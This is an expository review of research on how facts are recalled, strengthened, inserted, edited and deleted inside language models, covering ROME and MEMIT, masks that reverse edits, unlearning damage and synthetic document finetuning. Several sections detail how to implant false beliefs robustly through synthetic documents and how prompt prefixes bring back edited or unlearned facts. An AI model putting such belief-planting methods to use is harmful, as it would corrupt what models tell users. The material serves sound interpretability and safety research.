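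Reasoning before answering can strengthen recall without changing any weights. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with "Let me think." repeated to the same length. Accuracy on one question set still rose from 20.6% to 26.2%, so the extra computation helps even when the text carries no information. The content of the reasoning also helps. Asked for the tenth king of Nepal, the model gave a wrong name, but it got the right one after listing the earlier kings. Copying those related facts into the prompt also worked with reasoning switched off. On the same question set, 41.4% of answers were right when every intermediate fact was correct, compared with 26.4% when at least one was invented. A smaller gap remained when comparing attempts at the same question.

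Reinforcement learning can make such gains permanent. The model answers a question several times, and training makes the right answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely. Ma and Hewitt (2026), in *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, did this with GPT-OSS-20B, which reasons before answering. Accuracy rose from 60.1% to 70.0% on the trivia set used for training, and from 30.7% to 34.9% on a different set, Natural Questions. The trained model often reached the right answer sooner, but its reasoning didn't look clearly better.

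Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reasoning*, removed the reasoning and trained models to answer at once. They also removed test questions about any fact that appeared in training. On Natural Questions, accuracy changed as follows:

| Model | Before training | After supervised fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 30.2% | 29.5% | 46.4% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 22.8% | 25.4% | 36.9% |
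| Qwen2.5-7B | 21.4% | 23.7% | 34.1% |

Most of the gain came from answers the models could already produce sometimes. Where the right answer had appeared in 9–16 of 128 samples, training corrected the model's top answer about 52% of the time. Where it had never appeared, training did so only 6–13% of the time. With 256 attempts per question, the original models nearly matched the trained ones. Yang and colleagues conclude that the training moves probability to existing knowledge and adds no new facts. Some of the rare correct samples may have been lucky guesses, and the study measured only outputs, so it doesn't show whether the change lies in coefficients, attention or something else.

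Reinforcement learning strengthens facts but hardly inserts them, partly because it pushes so weakly on unlikely answers. Ordinary fine-tuning raises the score of an answer with probability p in proportion to 1 − p, so it pushes hardest on the answers the model is least likely to give. In the simplest form of reinforcement learning, with a reward of one for a right answer and zero for a wrong one, the average push is p(1 − p). At p = 0.01, the push is 0.99 in fine-tuning and 0.0099 in reinforcement learning. An answer that is never sampled gets no reward. On SimpleQA, where the models started at around 4–5%, reinforcement learning brought no meaningful improvement.

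### Whether strengthening is deletion run backwards

Deleting and strengthening a fact look like opposites in how they affect access to it. Hong and colleagues found that gradient unlearning mostly lowered coefficients and left values intact. Reinforcement learning seems to make stored answers easier to reach, and relearning a suppressed fact may be strengthening in this sense. But training can also add parts to a network, and then strengthening is not simply the reverse of deletion.

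The clearest case is from 2024 and concerns a skill, not a stored fact. Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, gave Llama-7B prompts such as "The apple is in Box F", followed by several other boxes and the question of what Box F contains. They found 72 attention heads that could do the task as well as the whole model, and then looked for the same heads in two versions fine-tuned on arithmetic, which are better at it:

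| Model | Whole model | The original 72 heads alone |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | 66% | 66% |
| Goat-7B (arithmetic) | 82% | 73% |
| FLoat-7B (arithmetic) | 82% | 72% |

Fine-tuning improved the original heads by 6–7 points, and the remaining 9–10 points of improvement required additional components. When the researchers searched the fine-tuned models from scratch, they found circuits of 175 heads that included nearly all of the original heads. The added heads did the same jobs as the originals. Copying the output of a fine-tuned model's answer-fetching heads into Llama-7B was enough to give it the fine-tuned model's accuracy.

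*Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) found a similar pattern in a task where the model must work out which of two people received something. Fine-tuning amplified the existing circuit and added components, but also strengthened heads that make the right answer less likely. Other kinds of training may have different effects. *Rewired or Gated?* (2026) cites a study of arithmetic in which the important components stayed the same while the connections between them changed.

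If facts behave like these skills, strengthening a fact leaves a model with more routes to the same answer. Strengthening and deletion would then differ even when they act on the same neurons, because training can strengthen a fact by improving one route but can delete it only by disabling every route that could produce the answer on its own. A developer who strengthens a fact and later reverses the change at the original site could leave the extra routes working.

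Strengthening one fact can also weaken another, which makes the contrast even less clear. Huang, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Pierce the Mists, Greet the Sky*, trained Pythia models on artificial patterns in which a common answer appeared 5 to 100 times as often as a rare one in the same context. At one stage of training, the models gave the common answer to almost every prompt that called for the rare one. They recovered as the rare cases made up more of the remaining error.

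There is still no direct evidence that training makes extra copies of a stored fact. Attention heads that track boxes are only a rough parallel. A researcher could look for such copies by strengthening a fact, deleting the key-value pairs that carried it before it was strengthened, and checking whether the model still answers "Paris". The control would be the same deletion in an unstrengthened model.

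## What changes inside a model when a fact is inserted

Studies of edited models suggest that the old fact largely survives and the new answer outweighs it, although ROME's formula makes a replacement look like overwriting. Synthetic document finetuning (SDF) produces insertions that are much harder to dislodge, but the old fact may survive there too.

### One mask that reverses thousands of edits

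ROME changes one MLP matrix, yet a model can usually recall a fact by several routes. In *One Mask to Rule Them All*, Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026) asked how such a local change overrides all of them, and whether edits to different facts do so in the same way. To look for weights that every edit depends on, they used a mask K of ones and zeros with the same shape as the edited matrix W′. Multiplying the two entry by entry gives a pruned matrix, W′ ⊙ K. A one keeps the edited weight, and a zero sets it to zero rather than restoring its value from before the edit. If ROME has made a model answer that Marie Curie discovered krypton, the mask succeeds when it makes "radium" more likely than "krypton" again.

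The researchers made 3,000 separate ROME edits, each starting from the original model and producing its own edited matrix. They then trained only a mask, which was shared across all the edits, and swapped in the matching matrix for each fact. A mask that undid only one edit would therefore have failed on the others. They trained the mask to make the old answer about 20 times as likely as the new one, remove at most about 10% of the weights, and keep the output probabilities close to those of the original model. For MEMIT, they edited 1,000 facts in one batch and trained the mask on the last of the edited layers. Each combination of method and model needed its own mask.

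They then tested the masks on edits that had played no part in the training:

| Method | Model | Weights removed from the layer | Old answer more likely than new | Top answer same as the original model's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | GPT-2 XL | 10.0% | 82% | 77% |
| ROME | LLaMA-3.2 3B | 10.0% | 79% | 72% |
| ROME | Qwen2.5 7B | 15.3% | 68% | 66% |
| MEMIT | GPT-2 XL | 4.5% | 74% | 78% |
| MEMIT | LLaMA-3.2 3B | 8.8% | 78% | 65% |
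| MEMIT | Qwen2.5 7B | 7.9% | 70% | 60% |

Without a mask, the edited models preferred the old answer in at most 7.2% of cases. The ROME masks also worked on ten relations they weren't trained on, reversing 77% of edits in GPT-2 XL and 59% in LLaMA-3.2. They therefore can't depend only on features specific to the relations used in training.

Only 18% of the weights the mask removes are ones that ROME had changed a lot, so the mask does more than undo the largest changes. Removing the weights with the largest changes also reverses over 90% of edits, but it requires removing 30% of the layer.

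In a further experiment, Holmov and colleagues kept the mask in place while ROME computed its edits, and the share of successful edits fell from 98% to 38%. They conclude that edits need the masked weights to succeed. This is a little too strong, since more than a third of the edits still succeeded. The mask also disables part of the matrix that ROME writes to, which could hinder editing even if those weights had no special role. A random mask of the same size would be a good control.

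### How the new answer outweighs the old one

To see how the edits affect the rest of the network, the same researchers used the logit lens to measure how much each layer adds to an answer's score. In GPT-2 XL, ROME raised the edited layer's contribution 35-fold, from 0.13 to 4.55. Later attention layers then added far more to the new answer's score than they had added to the old answer's before the edit. In LLaMA-3.2, the edited layer's contribution grew only modestly, but the contribution from attention rose sharply in layers 19–21. In both models, the later MLP layers contributed about as much to the old answer as to the new one. Applying the mask removed the jump in attention's contribution and left most MLP contributions unchanged.

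Holmov and colleagues call this mechanism overattention. The edited layer writes an unusually strong signal, and attention in later layers carries it to the position where the model predicts the answer. The old fact then has too little influence to appear in the output. In the three-city example, suppose the rest of the network still adds 2 to the score of "Paris" and attention now adds 5 to the score of "Lyon". "Lyon" then has a probability of 0.95 and "Paris" 0.05. Removing the 5 returns "Paris" to 0.787, its probability before the edit.

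Part of this result is expected because ROME edits only one layer, so whatever the other layers store about the old fact must survive. The mask experiment also shows that what survives is usually enough to bring back the old answer, and that edits to quite different facts suppress the old answers through the same weights.

The attention part of the explanation is less certain because it is inferred from what attention layers add to the answer's score. That contribution would also rise if the heads attended to the subject as before but copied a stronger signal. The effect also differs greatly in size between models. After a ROME edit, the new answer had an average probability of 0.87 in GPT-2 XL but only about 0.0002 in LLaMA-3.2, so the LLaMA results are about which of two unlikely answers ranks higher.

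A second study supports the role of attention with a different measure. Cao, Wang and Schütze (2026), in *The Anatomy of an Edit*, compared GPT-2 XL and LLaMA2-7B before and after editing. They defined the contribution of a component c to an answer y as

C(y) = log p(y | h + c) − log p(y | h)

where h is the residual stream just before the component adds its output. They calculated how C changed for the old and new answers, averaging over about 50 successful edits for each method. Attention in the middle and late layers did most of the work of promoting the new answer. MLP layers contributed almost nothing to this in GPT-2 XL and a modest amount in LLaMA2-7B. In the middle layers, attention and MLP layers together made the old answer less likely.

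This last finding seems to conflict with the mask study, in which the later MLP layers continued to support the old answer. The way suppression is measured may explain some of the difference. A component that raises the score of "Lyon" lowers the probability of "Paris" even if it does not change the score of "Paris". Cao and colleagues would count that as suppression, though it would not count as suppression in a study of scores.

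ROME, MEMIT, ordinary fine-tuning and in-context editing all produced roughly the same pattern. In-context editing states the new fact in the prompt and leaves the weights unchanged, so it can't erase anything the model has stored. A model can therefore show this pattern with the old fact fully intact.

Cao and colleagues built on these observations with an editing method that changes the model's activations but not its weights. For prompts about the edited fact, it shifts activations towards those the model has on prompts for the new answer. Shifting attention outputs in layers 15–40 of GPT-2 XL produced the new answer in 98% of cases, compared with 3% for shifting MLP outputs in the same layers. In LLaMA2-7B, the figures were 94% and 0% in layers 13–31. A change in attention is therefore enough to insert an answer. The MLP layers still matter in ROME, which writes to them at the subject's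 last token, after which attention carries the result onwards.

### When the old answer comes back

If an edit leaves the old fact in place, the right prompt might bring it back. Xie, Cao and colleagues (2025) call this superficial editing in *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing*. In their example, an edited Llama 3 model correctly names Donald Trump as president of the United States, but goes back to Joe Biden if the prompt first asks whether Biden is the president. They tried three kinds of prefix: a question like this one, a Wikipedia summary of the old answer, and repetition of the old answer.

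With the Wikipedia prefix, Llama 3 8B returned to the old answer after 55% of ROME edits, 53% of MEMIT edits and 73% of AlphaEdit edits. The test set contains only facts that had reverted after editing with ROME, MEMIT or a third method, so these figures show that several methods share the weakness, but not how often it occurs for edits in general.

The researchers traced the reversal by copying the residual stream from a run with the prefix into a run without it. At the subject's last token, the copied activations mattered in the early layers, where the prefix weakened the build-up of the new answer but did little to build up the old one. At the final position, they mattered in the late layers, where the old answer overtook the new one. A few attention heads were partly responsible. In Llama 3 8B edited with ROME, the old answer had an average probability of 57% with the prefix, and the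 new one had 16%. When the researchers switched off the heads that promoted the old answer most strongly, its probability fell to 36% and that of the new answer rose to 21%. The old answer was still more likely, so other parts of the model also help restore it.

The prefixes contain or describe the old answer, so the heads could be copying "Biden" from the prompt rather than recalling the stored fact. A prefix that repeated an unrelated name would help separate copying from recall. The mask study is better evidence on whether the stored fact resurfaces, because its prompts do not mention the old answer.

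Xie and colleagues also applied their analysis to deletion, making theirs one of the few studies to examine two of the operations with the same tools. They broke down each head's output into a sum of fixed directions and removed the 10% of directions that most promoted the old answer. In Llama 3 8B edited with ROME, the old answer's probability fell from 61% to 49%. In smaller Llama models that still gave the old answer after unlearning, it fell from 54% to 29%. The same kind of component thus seems to bring back the old answer in both failed deletions and failed replacements.

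One response is to edit attention layers as well as MLP layers. *Balancing Knowledge Updates* (2025) treats both as key-value memories and divides the update between them according to how much each contributes to recall.

All this evidence comes from edits that replaced an existing fact, and the mask study covers only ROME and MEMIT. If the model had never encountered a company, there would be no old answer for a mask or a prefix to bring back. Inserting a fact about that company might still rely on a strong signal that attention carries forward, but these experiments can't show whether it does.

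### Training on documents that assume the claim

SDF changes the model through gradient training, without choosing a layer or a target vector as ROME does. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) used it in *Believe It or Not* to insert 24 false claims, one at a time, into Llama 3.3 70B. For each claim, they wrote several paragraphs describing a world in which it is true. A language model used this description to write and then revise 40,000 documents, such as news articles, academic papers and textbook passages. The documents averaged about 500 tokens, or 20 million tokens per claim. The researchers mixed in 40,000 ordinary web pages so that the trained model would not bring up the claim in unrelated contexts.

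SDF was compared with two alternatives, a system prompt and AlphaEdit. The system prompt asserted the claim and was chosen as the most convincing of 20. AlphaEdit received each description as a list of short single-sentence facts.

They measured success by belief depth, meaning how closely an inserted claim behaves like something the model learned in pretraining. It has three parts. The first is generality, or whether the model uses the claim in tasks that never mention it. After inserting the claim that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F, for example, the researchers asked the model for smart-oven software and for an estimate of a bakery's maintenance budget. The second is robustness, which they tested by telling the model that it had been trained on something false, asking it to find errors in a text that stated the claim, and having another model argue against the claim over several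 turns. The third is whether the model represents the claim internally the way it represents true statements.

AlphaEdit did badly throughout, often inserting one aspect of a claim without the rest. The system prompt worked well on the tests of generality but failed when the model was challenged. SDF usually passed both kinds of test, except on claims that contradict basic knowledge of the world. SDF models sometimes responded to challenges by citing invented details from their training documents. In a Qwen3 32B model, up to 1,200 tokens of critical reflection did not consistently weaken the inserted claims.

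The comparison is somewhat unfair to AlphaEdit, which is designed to link one subject to one object. Some claims did not fit that form, such as the margin by which Kansas voters supposedly passed an abortion amendment. Without context, the separate edits did not form a coherent story, but including it made the representation of the subject noisy. Giving AlphaEdit many more rewordings of each fact did not help, so the shortage of data is probably not the whole explanation. The result does not show that AlphaEdit would do as badly on a simple edit, such as a change of capital.

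SDF seems to work better because its documents are varied. Slocum and colleagues kept the number of documents fixed and varied how many different prompts had generated them. Paraphrases of a single description worked about as well as varied documents for direct questions, but much worse when the model had to apply the claim indirectly. The rank of the weight change matters less. Training that could add only a rank-one change to each adapted matrix also inserted claims well, though it needed ten passes through the documents instead of one. ROME's updates are also rank-one, so low rank alone does not explain why they are shallow.

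How a document presents a claim can also matter. A warning at the top that the document was false weakened insertion only for the least plausible claims. But when the researchers trained on chats in which a system prompt stated that the claim was false and told the model to pretend otherwise, the claim did not carry over to normal use. They suggest that this training changed how the model role-plays but not its ordinary answers. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) warns that SDF itself might produce something like role-play, so researchers still have to check each inserted claim.

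### Whether the inserted claim looks true from inside

Slocum and colleagues trained a probe to tell true statements from false ones, using layer 35 activations for 200 general-knowledge statements. After SDF, the probe mostly classified the inserted false claims as true and the correct facts as false, except for the least plausible claims. Putting the claims in the system prompt had a similar effect, even though the model abandons claims inserted that way when challenged. The probe's result is therefore weak evidence of a lasting change.

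A harder test asked whether any linear probe could pick out the inserted falsehoods. For this the researchers inserted 20 false and 20 true claims into Llama 3.1 8B and added 20 topics that they had not touched. They trained a probe on 59 of these topics and tested it on the remaining one, repeating this for each topic. The inserted true claims ensured that the probe could not succeed merely by detecting recent training on synthetic text. The results for SDF depended on how plausible the claim was beforehand:

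| Type of claim | Example | What the model holds beforehand | Did the probe detect the false claims? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event after the training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | Nothing that contradicts it | No |
| Event before the training data ends | Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | A report of the real event | Two of five |
| Subtle technical error | Roman concrete heals itself by absorbing methane | Background knowledge that conflicts with it | Yes |
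| Obvious falsehood | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Basic knowledge that contradicts it | Yes |

If a probe can detect an inserted claim, that does not mean the model treats the claim as false. When the researchers examined such a probe with a sparse autoencoder, some of its features responded to false statements and conspiracy theories, but others responded to hypothetical scenarios or to whether something was normal or unusual. The probe may have picked up on words of surprise, which are far more common in the synthetic documents than in ordinary web text.

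SDF also changes a model's activations on text unrelated to the inserted claim. Slocum and colleagues averaged the difference in activations between a small Qwen model before and after SDF, measured on unrelated web text. The difference pointed towards words from the inserted topic, and amplifying it made the model write text like the SDF documents. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) reports that using fewer training documents or more unrelated text weakens this bias, but also affects how firmly the model holds the claim. An ordinary fact from pretraining probably would not affect activations on unrelated text, so this is one way SDF differs from natural learning.

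*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (Sutradhar and Roger, 2026) used a refinement of the logit lens, mainly on Qwen3 8B, to count how often words such as "false" and "wrong" appeared in the middle layers while the model processed an answer. These words appeared often when the original model processed a false claim. After SDF on a particular claim, they became rare for that claim but stayed common for other false claims, so SDF had not simply made the model less sensitive to falsehood in general.

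They also trained a single model on documents about many claims, each document preceded by its claim in a special tag. They then filled the tag with claims the model had never trained on. After training on 10,000 claims, the model answered simple questions in line with the new claim, without citing the prompt, 86% of the time, compared with 9% for the original model. Words for falsehood were rare here too. The new claims existed only in the prompt, so a model can process a claim as if it were true without storing it in the weights. The lens and the truth probe measure how the model treats a claim, so they don't show where the claim is stored.

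### Does an existing answer matter more than the method?

In these studies, the closest case to inserting a fact where the model had none before is a claim about an event after the training data ends. SDF inserted such claims in a form that no probe could detect, but the same was true of three of the five claims that contradicted a recent event in the training data. Whether the model already has an answer therefore does not separate easy insertions from hard ones. Plausibility is a better predictor, since the probability that the unedited model gave to the false option explained around 60% of the variation in SDF's success on most measures.

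The later events are not a perfect test. Slocum and colleagues chose surprising real events and inserted claims that these events had not happened, which the unedited model often rated as likely anyway. The model also already had information about Indonesia and BRICS, so this differs from teaching it about a company absent from its training data. Having no prior does not always help, either. In the experiments with the tag, claims about later events did worst relative to ordinary SDF, because the model tended to attribute them to the prompt.

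Replacing a fact still differs in one way from inserting one where the model had no prior, because the old answer can remain available. This is clearest for ROME and MEMIT, but there are also signs of it after SDF. The Qwen model's reasoning about cakes mentioned that 350°F is the common advice but ended with 450°F. A new fact can fade with further training, but the model then has no earlier answer to return to.

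The editing method appears to matter more than whether the developer is deleting a fact or replacing it. Slocum and colleagues inserted the same claims with each method, and the results ranged from disconnected fragments to claims the model maintained in a debate. Shallow deletion and shallow replacement, however, look fairly similar. Gradient unlearning left the MLP values in place in Hong and colleagues' experiments, ROME leaves most of the old fact in place, and after either operation the old answer can return through late attention heads. This conclusion rests on comparing separate studies, since the SDF experiments include no deletions and none of these studies applied the mask or the attribution method to an SDF model. Even the best method works better for some claims than for others. A model trained on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but identified it as the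 error when asked what was wrong with a text that stated it.

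## How far each change spreads to other knowledge and abilities

If a developer makes a model give "Lyon" as the capital of France, some of its other answers should change as a consequence. For instance, it should no longer say that the Eiffel Tower stands in the French capital. Neighbours, which are facts that resemble the edited one, such as the capital of Spain, should stay the same. So should general ability, such as answering law exam questions or following instructions. A change spreads too little if it misses consequences and too far if it alters neighbours or general ability, and a single change can do both.

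Deleting a fact can also affect related knowledge. If a model no longer names France's capital but still describes the Eiffel Tower both as a landmark of the French capital and as a building in Paris, a user can infer the deleted fact. In *RippleBench*, Rinberg, Shilov and colleagues (2025) regard some spread as unavoidable, because removing a fact completely would also mean removing the details that reveal it.

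### Editing and unlearning side by side

*KnowledgeSmith* treats editing and unlearning as one objective with different targets, and contains the broadest direct comparison of how their effects spread. It applied one editing method, AlphaEdit, and one unlearning method, ReLearn, to 13 models with 1 to 123 billion parameters. It changed one fact at a time in biology, economics, history or physics, such as the year scientists discovered the DNA double helix.

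They sorted questions about each fact into three levels. Root questions are general ("What is the DNA double helix?"), intermediate questions concern its role in the field ("How did the DNA double helix change molecular biology?"), and leaf questions are about specific cases, such as its influence on genetics research. They applied each method at each level, using from 1 to 10,000 examples, and tested the models with four-option questions. They also asked open-ended questions, had GPT-4o judge the answers, and sorted the failures into six types:

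| Failure | Example after changing 1953 to 1955 | Editing | Unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under-forgetting | The model still answers 1953 | 20% | 35% |
| Over-spreading | The year of RNA's discovery changes too | 35% | 15% |
| Contradiction | The model gives both 1953 and 1955 | 30% | 12% |
| Knowledge drift | The model makes errors about cell structure | 18% | 10% |
| Weaker instruction-following | The model can't explain DNA replication in steps | 22% | 18% |
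| More invention | The model invents a molecule called "X-DNA" | 5% | 4% |

Editing tends to change too much, while unlearning tends to change too little. The paper reports these problems as percentages of observed failures, but the percentages add up to 130% for editing and 94% for unlearning, so it isn't clear what total they refer to.

The comparison is also weaker evidence about deletion than the column heading suggests. ReLearn trains the model towards a rewritten fact here, so both columns describe ways of replacing a fact. Each side has only one main method, so the gap could come from AlphaEdit and ReLearn rather than from editing and unlearning in general. The researchers also tested the editor MEND and gradient ascent, which does delete facts. They reported only accuracy at each level for these two methods, not rates of over-spreading, so the results don't repeat the comparison.

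A method that barely changes its target will probably have little effect on other knowledge too. Llama-3-8B's accuracy on the biology questions after unlearning was 16.67% at every level and with every number of examples, which suggests that ReLearn had almost no effect on that fact. Many of the other scores for both methods are close to the 25% expected from guessing. They also differ in steps of about 4.2 points, as they would on a test of only 24 questions. A fair comparison would match the two methods on how well they changed the target before measuring what else they changed.

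The paper's separate measures of spread have a similar weakness. The researchers define over-spreading as the change in a model's answers to related questions and under-spreading as the share of those answers that stay the same. If the first measure counts changed answers, the two always add up to 100%, so a method that scores badly on one scores well on the other. Also, some related questions ask about consequences of the change, so a changed answer may be correct.

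The paper also leaves unclear which facts are most at risk. Its introduction says over-spreading is worse at higher levels, but its results section says it is worse at lower ones. The paper is also inconsistent about the levels, treating the question of when the double helix was discovered as a leaf question in one place and a root question in another.

### Damage to general ability

The clearest difference between the two methods is in general ability. The researchers measured it with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, on which guessing also gives 25%. For each Llama model there were 12 settings, one for each combination of four subjects and three levels. After training on 1,000 examples, the number of settings in which the MMLU score fell below 30% was:

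| Model | MMLU score after one example (editing, unlearning) | Below 30% after editing | Below 30% after unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 44%, 33% | 7 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 59%, 59% | 12 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
| Llama-3-8B | 63%, 63% | 2 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 81%, 81% | 0 of 12 | 0 of 12 |

Editing reduced the 3-billion-parameter model to chance-level performance in every setting, even though all 1,000 examples concerned the same fact. The 70-billion-parameter model showed no measurable loss. Model size therefore matters at least as much as the choice between these two methods, although repeating one edit in a thousand forms is an unusual way to use AlphaEdit.

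The evidence from other model families is weaker. The published accuracy tables give the same figures for editing and unlearning in both Mistral models and Gemma-7B, and nearly the same in Gemma-2B. Two different methods are unlikely to agree to two decimal places, so the figures for these four models probably can't be used to compare the methods. The Qwen models mostly kept their MMLU scores under both methods, with a few sharp drops after edits to leaf facts.

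On other tests, the differences were smaller or even reversed. When the models answered freely and another model graded them, they scored about 49% after either method. Scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods, were 76% after both. The researchers also changed five facts in succession in three models. As later changes accumulated, accuracy on the first fact fell from 55.0% to 53.5% with editing, but from 54.2% to 27.2% with unlearning. This part of the paper calls unlearning "inherently more disruptive", whereas the main text describes it as the stable option. Both could be true if a single round of ReLearn has little effect but repeated rounds interfere with one another.

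### Rotating and shrinking

The same paper offers a geometric explanation for these patterns. Every weight matrix factors into three parts,

W = UΣVᵀ

where V contains the input directions to which the matrix responds, U contains the matching output directions, and the numbers in Σ, called singular values, set how strongly each input direction produces its output. A change to U or V rotates directions, and a change to Σ stretches or shrinks them.

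Suppose a layer's output for France is (2, 0), where the first number raises the score of "Paris" and the second raises that of "Lyon". Rotating this output by 90 degrees gives (0, 2), so the layer now raises the score of "Lyon" as much as it used to raise that of "Paris". Shrinking the original output to a tenth gives (0.2, 0), which raises the score of "Paris" less and still doesn't raise that of "Lyon".

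*KnowledgeSmith* reports that editing mainly rotates directions inside the model, while unlearning mainly shrinks them. Rotating a direction also redirects anything else that uses it, which would explain why edits spread too far. Shrinking weakens a direction without turning it towards a new answer, and *KnowledgeSmith* connects this with forgetting that stays close to its target.

The measurements only partly fit this account. Unlearning did shrink the singular values more sharply than editing did. But U and V stayed closely aligned with their original directions after editing and were less stable after unlearning, so unlearning may have rotated the weights more. Shrinking a direction should also weaken every fact that uses it, so it's not obvious why the effects of shrinking would stay local. And ReLearn can't succeed by shrinking alone, because it trains the model towards a new answer.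 These measurements describe how the two methods changed the weights, but they don't yet explain how far the changes spread.

### Consequences that an insertion misses

RippleEdits, a benchmark of about 5,000 edits by Cohen and colleagues, is the standard test of whether a model also updates the facts that follow from an edit. For example, if an edit makes Jack Depp the son of Johnny Depp, the model should also treat him as the brother of Lily-Rose Depp. According to the survey *Memory in Large Language Models* (2025), methods that change weights passed fewer than half of these tests. Stating the new fact in the prompt worked better, and larger models handled the consequences better than smaller ones.

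The way these edits work may explain the gap. An edit such as ROME's changes the signal the model produces when it processes the subject's name, so a question that depends on the fact without naming the subject may never trigger the edit. When the fact is in the prompt, the model can at least combine it with its other knowledge.

RippleEdits also tests whether an edit damages related facts that should stay the same. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* reports results for 100 edits about popular subjects, with Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models as baselines. These baselines correctly answered only 41–65% of questions about other facts on the same subject, depending on the condition. But they always kept existing answers that should remain valid alongside a new one, such as a person's other siblings after an edit adds a brother. The scores count only successful edits, of which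 there were 18 to 99 per condition, so small differences between conditions mean little.

Editing a fact can damage other facts about the same subject. *CLaRE-ty Amid Chaos* (2026) distinguishes this from damage to facts about other subjects whose internal representations overlap with the edited subject's. Those facts may have no obvious connection to the edit, so a test that only checks facts about the edited subject would miss the damage to them.

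Inserting a claim does not have to leave out its consequences. Synthetic document finetuning did much better on Slocum and colleagues' indirect tasks, probably because varied documents can teach many consequences along with the claim.

### New facts that turn up in the wrong places

An insertion can also make a model use the new answer where it doesn't belong. Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025), in *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*, trained a model on a text that associates joy with the colour vermilion. Afterwards, the model also used "vermilion" for the colour of sand, polluted water and human skin, an effect they call priming.

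To study it, they generated 1,320 short texts, ranging from true facts through fantastical stories to randomly shuffled words. Each text contained one of 12 keywords, all of them colours, places, jobs or foods. In each run, a single text took one of the eight places in a training batch, for 20 to 40 batches in a row. The researchers then measured how much more likely the keyword had become after unrelated sentence openings on the same theme:

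priming = average of (probability after training / probability before training)

If the probability of "vermilion" after "The color of the sand typically is" rises from 0.0001 to 0.01, that opening contributes a score of 100.

The best predictor of priming was the probability the model assigned to the keyword in the new text before training. Texts caused priming when this probability was below about one in a thousand, and very little otherwise. This held for PaLM 2, Gemma and Llama models. Three exposures to a text, spaced 20 batches apart, were enough to produce the pattern. Priming was much weaker on other themes, so a text about a colour had little effect on sentences about countries or jobs. The link between keyword probability and priming was much weaker when the text appeared only in the prompt.

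One possible explanation is that learning a surprising text requires a larger change to the model. In PaLM 2, priming grew along with memorisation of the text during the first few training steps, but in Llama and Gemma it did not. Sun and colleagues say they don't know the mechanism.

They found two ways to reduce priming. The simpler one rewrites the text to make the surprising word less surprising. For the claim that a ripe banana is vermilion, the rewritten version first describes the fruit as bright red-orange and only then calls it vermilion. For the texts that had caused the most priming, this reduced the priming score by a median of 75% in PaLM 2 and 50% in Gemma and Llama, while the models still learned the original claim. Because the content stayed nearly the same, this is good evidence that the word's initial improbability helps cause priming and isn't just correlated with it.

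The other remedy discards the largest 8% of weight changes and keeps the rest. In PaLM 2, this reduced priming by a median of 96%, while leaving memorisation largely intact and prediction of ordinary Wikipedia text no worse. The discovery was accidental. Keeping only the largest 15% of changes had preserved both memorisation and priming. Together, these results suggest that the model records the new text in more weights than it needs, and that the largest changes cause most of the priming.

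Synthetic document finetuning inserts implausible claims less reliably. These claims may also be more likely to affect unrelated answers, as is text to which the model assigns low probability. However, Sun and colleagues measured the probability of a word, not the plausibility of a claim, and they did not test ROME or other editing methods.

Gekhman and colleagues also found that models began to answer familiar questions wrongly after learning facts that were new to them. Some of the old knowledge may still be stored but harder to access. *InstructReplay* (2026) cites evidence that forgetting after fine-tuning often reflects a change in how a model responds rather than a loss of the underlying ability.

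### Damage around a deletion

A model can make "Paris" less probable without forgetting that it is the capital of France. It may instead lose some of its grasp of the word "capital", or of the fact that "is" calls for an answer. Sondej and Yang (2025), in *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*, use this example to explain why deleting one fact harms related facts. They compared the weight update that unlearns "The capital of France is Paris" with the update for "The capital of Spain is Madrid" and found a cosine similarity of 0.84, which they describe as unlearning Madrid "84% as strongly".

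The reason lies in how gradient training computes an update. For a single token, the change to an MLP matrix is the product of two vectors, the incoming activation a and the gradient g that flows back from the loss. The similarity of two updates is then

cos(update₁, update₂) = cos(a₁, a₂) × cos(g₁, g₂)

An activation similarity of 0.95 and a gradient similarity of 0.88, for instance, would give about 0.84. The two sentences differ only in their names, so the layer receives mostly the same input for both just before the answer. The change spills over as it did between France and Italy in the three-city example, but here the overlap comes from a real model. The 0.84 measures how similar the directions of the two updates are, so accuracy on Madrid won't necessarily fall 84% as much as accuracy on Paris.

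Measurements of outputs support this. *What Should LLMs Forget* (2026) finds that, among the facts a model should keep, those whose representations lie closest to the deleted material change most after unlearning. Hong and colleagues applied four unlearning methods, including DPO and NPO, to well-known concepts such as Harry Potter and compared each model's answers with those it gave before unlearning. As answers about the concept moved further from the originals, answers to unrelated questions did too. They measured this with BLEU, which counts overlapping words, so some of the change could be rewording rather than error.

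The most detailed map of the damage comes from Rinberg and colleagues, who measured it as a function of distance from the target:

spread(x) = average over topics at distance x of (accuracy before − accuracy after)

They started from 584 topics in WMDP, a benchmark of hazardous knowledge, and used the similarity of Wikipedia articles to find up to 1,000 neighbouring topics for each. The list for the 2001 anthrax attacks, for example, includes anthrax weaponization, the anthrax bacterium and, further down, a data leak at the genetic-testing company 23andMe. They tested eight unlearned versions of Llama-3-8B on about 353,000 questions.

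All eight methods did the most damage close to the target, and for nearly all of them accuracy recovered with distance. It recovered smoothly with ELM, which erases a concept by training the model to respond as if it knew little about it. Accuracy dropped steeply and stayed low at every distance with gradient difference and with TAR, which is designed to resist relearning. Three other base models gave almost the same curves, so the shape seems to depend more on the method than on the model. Earlier evaluations of the same unlearned models reported little loss on MMLU, probably because most of its questions are far from the deleted topics.

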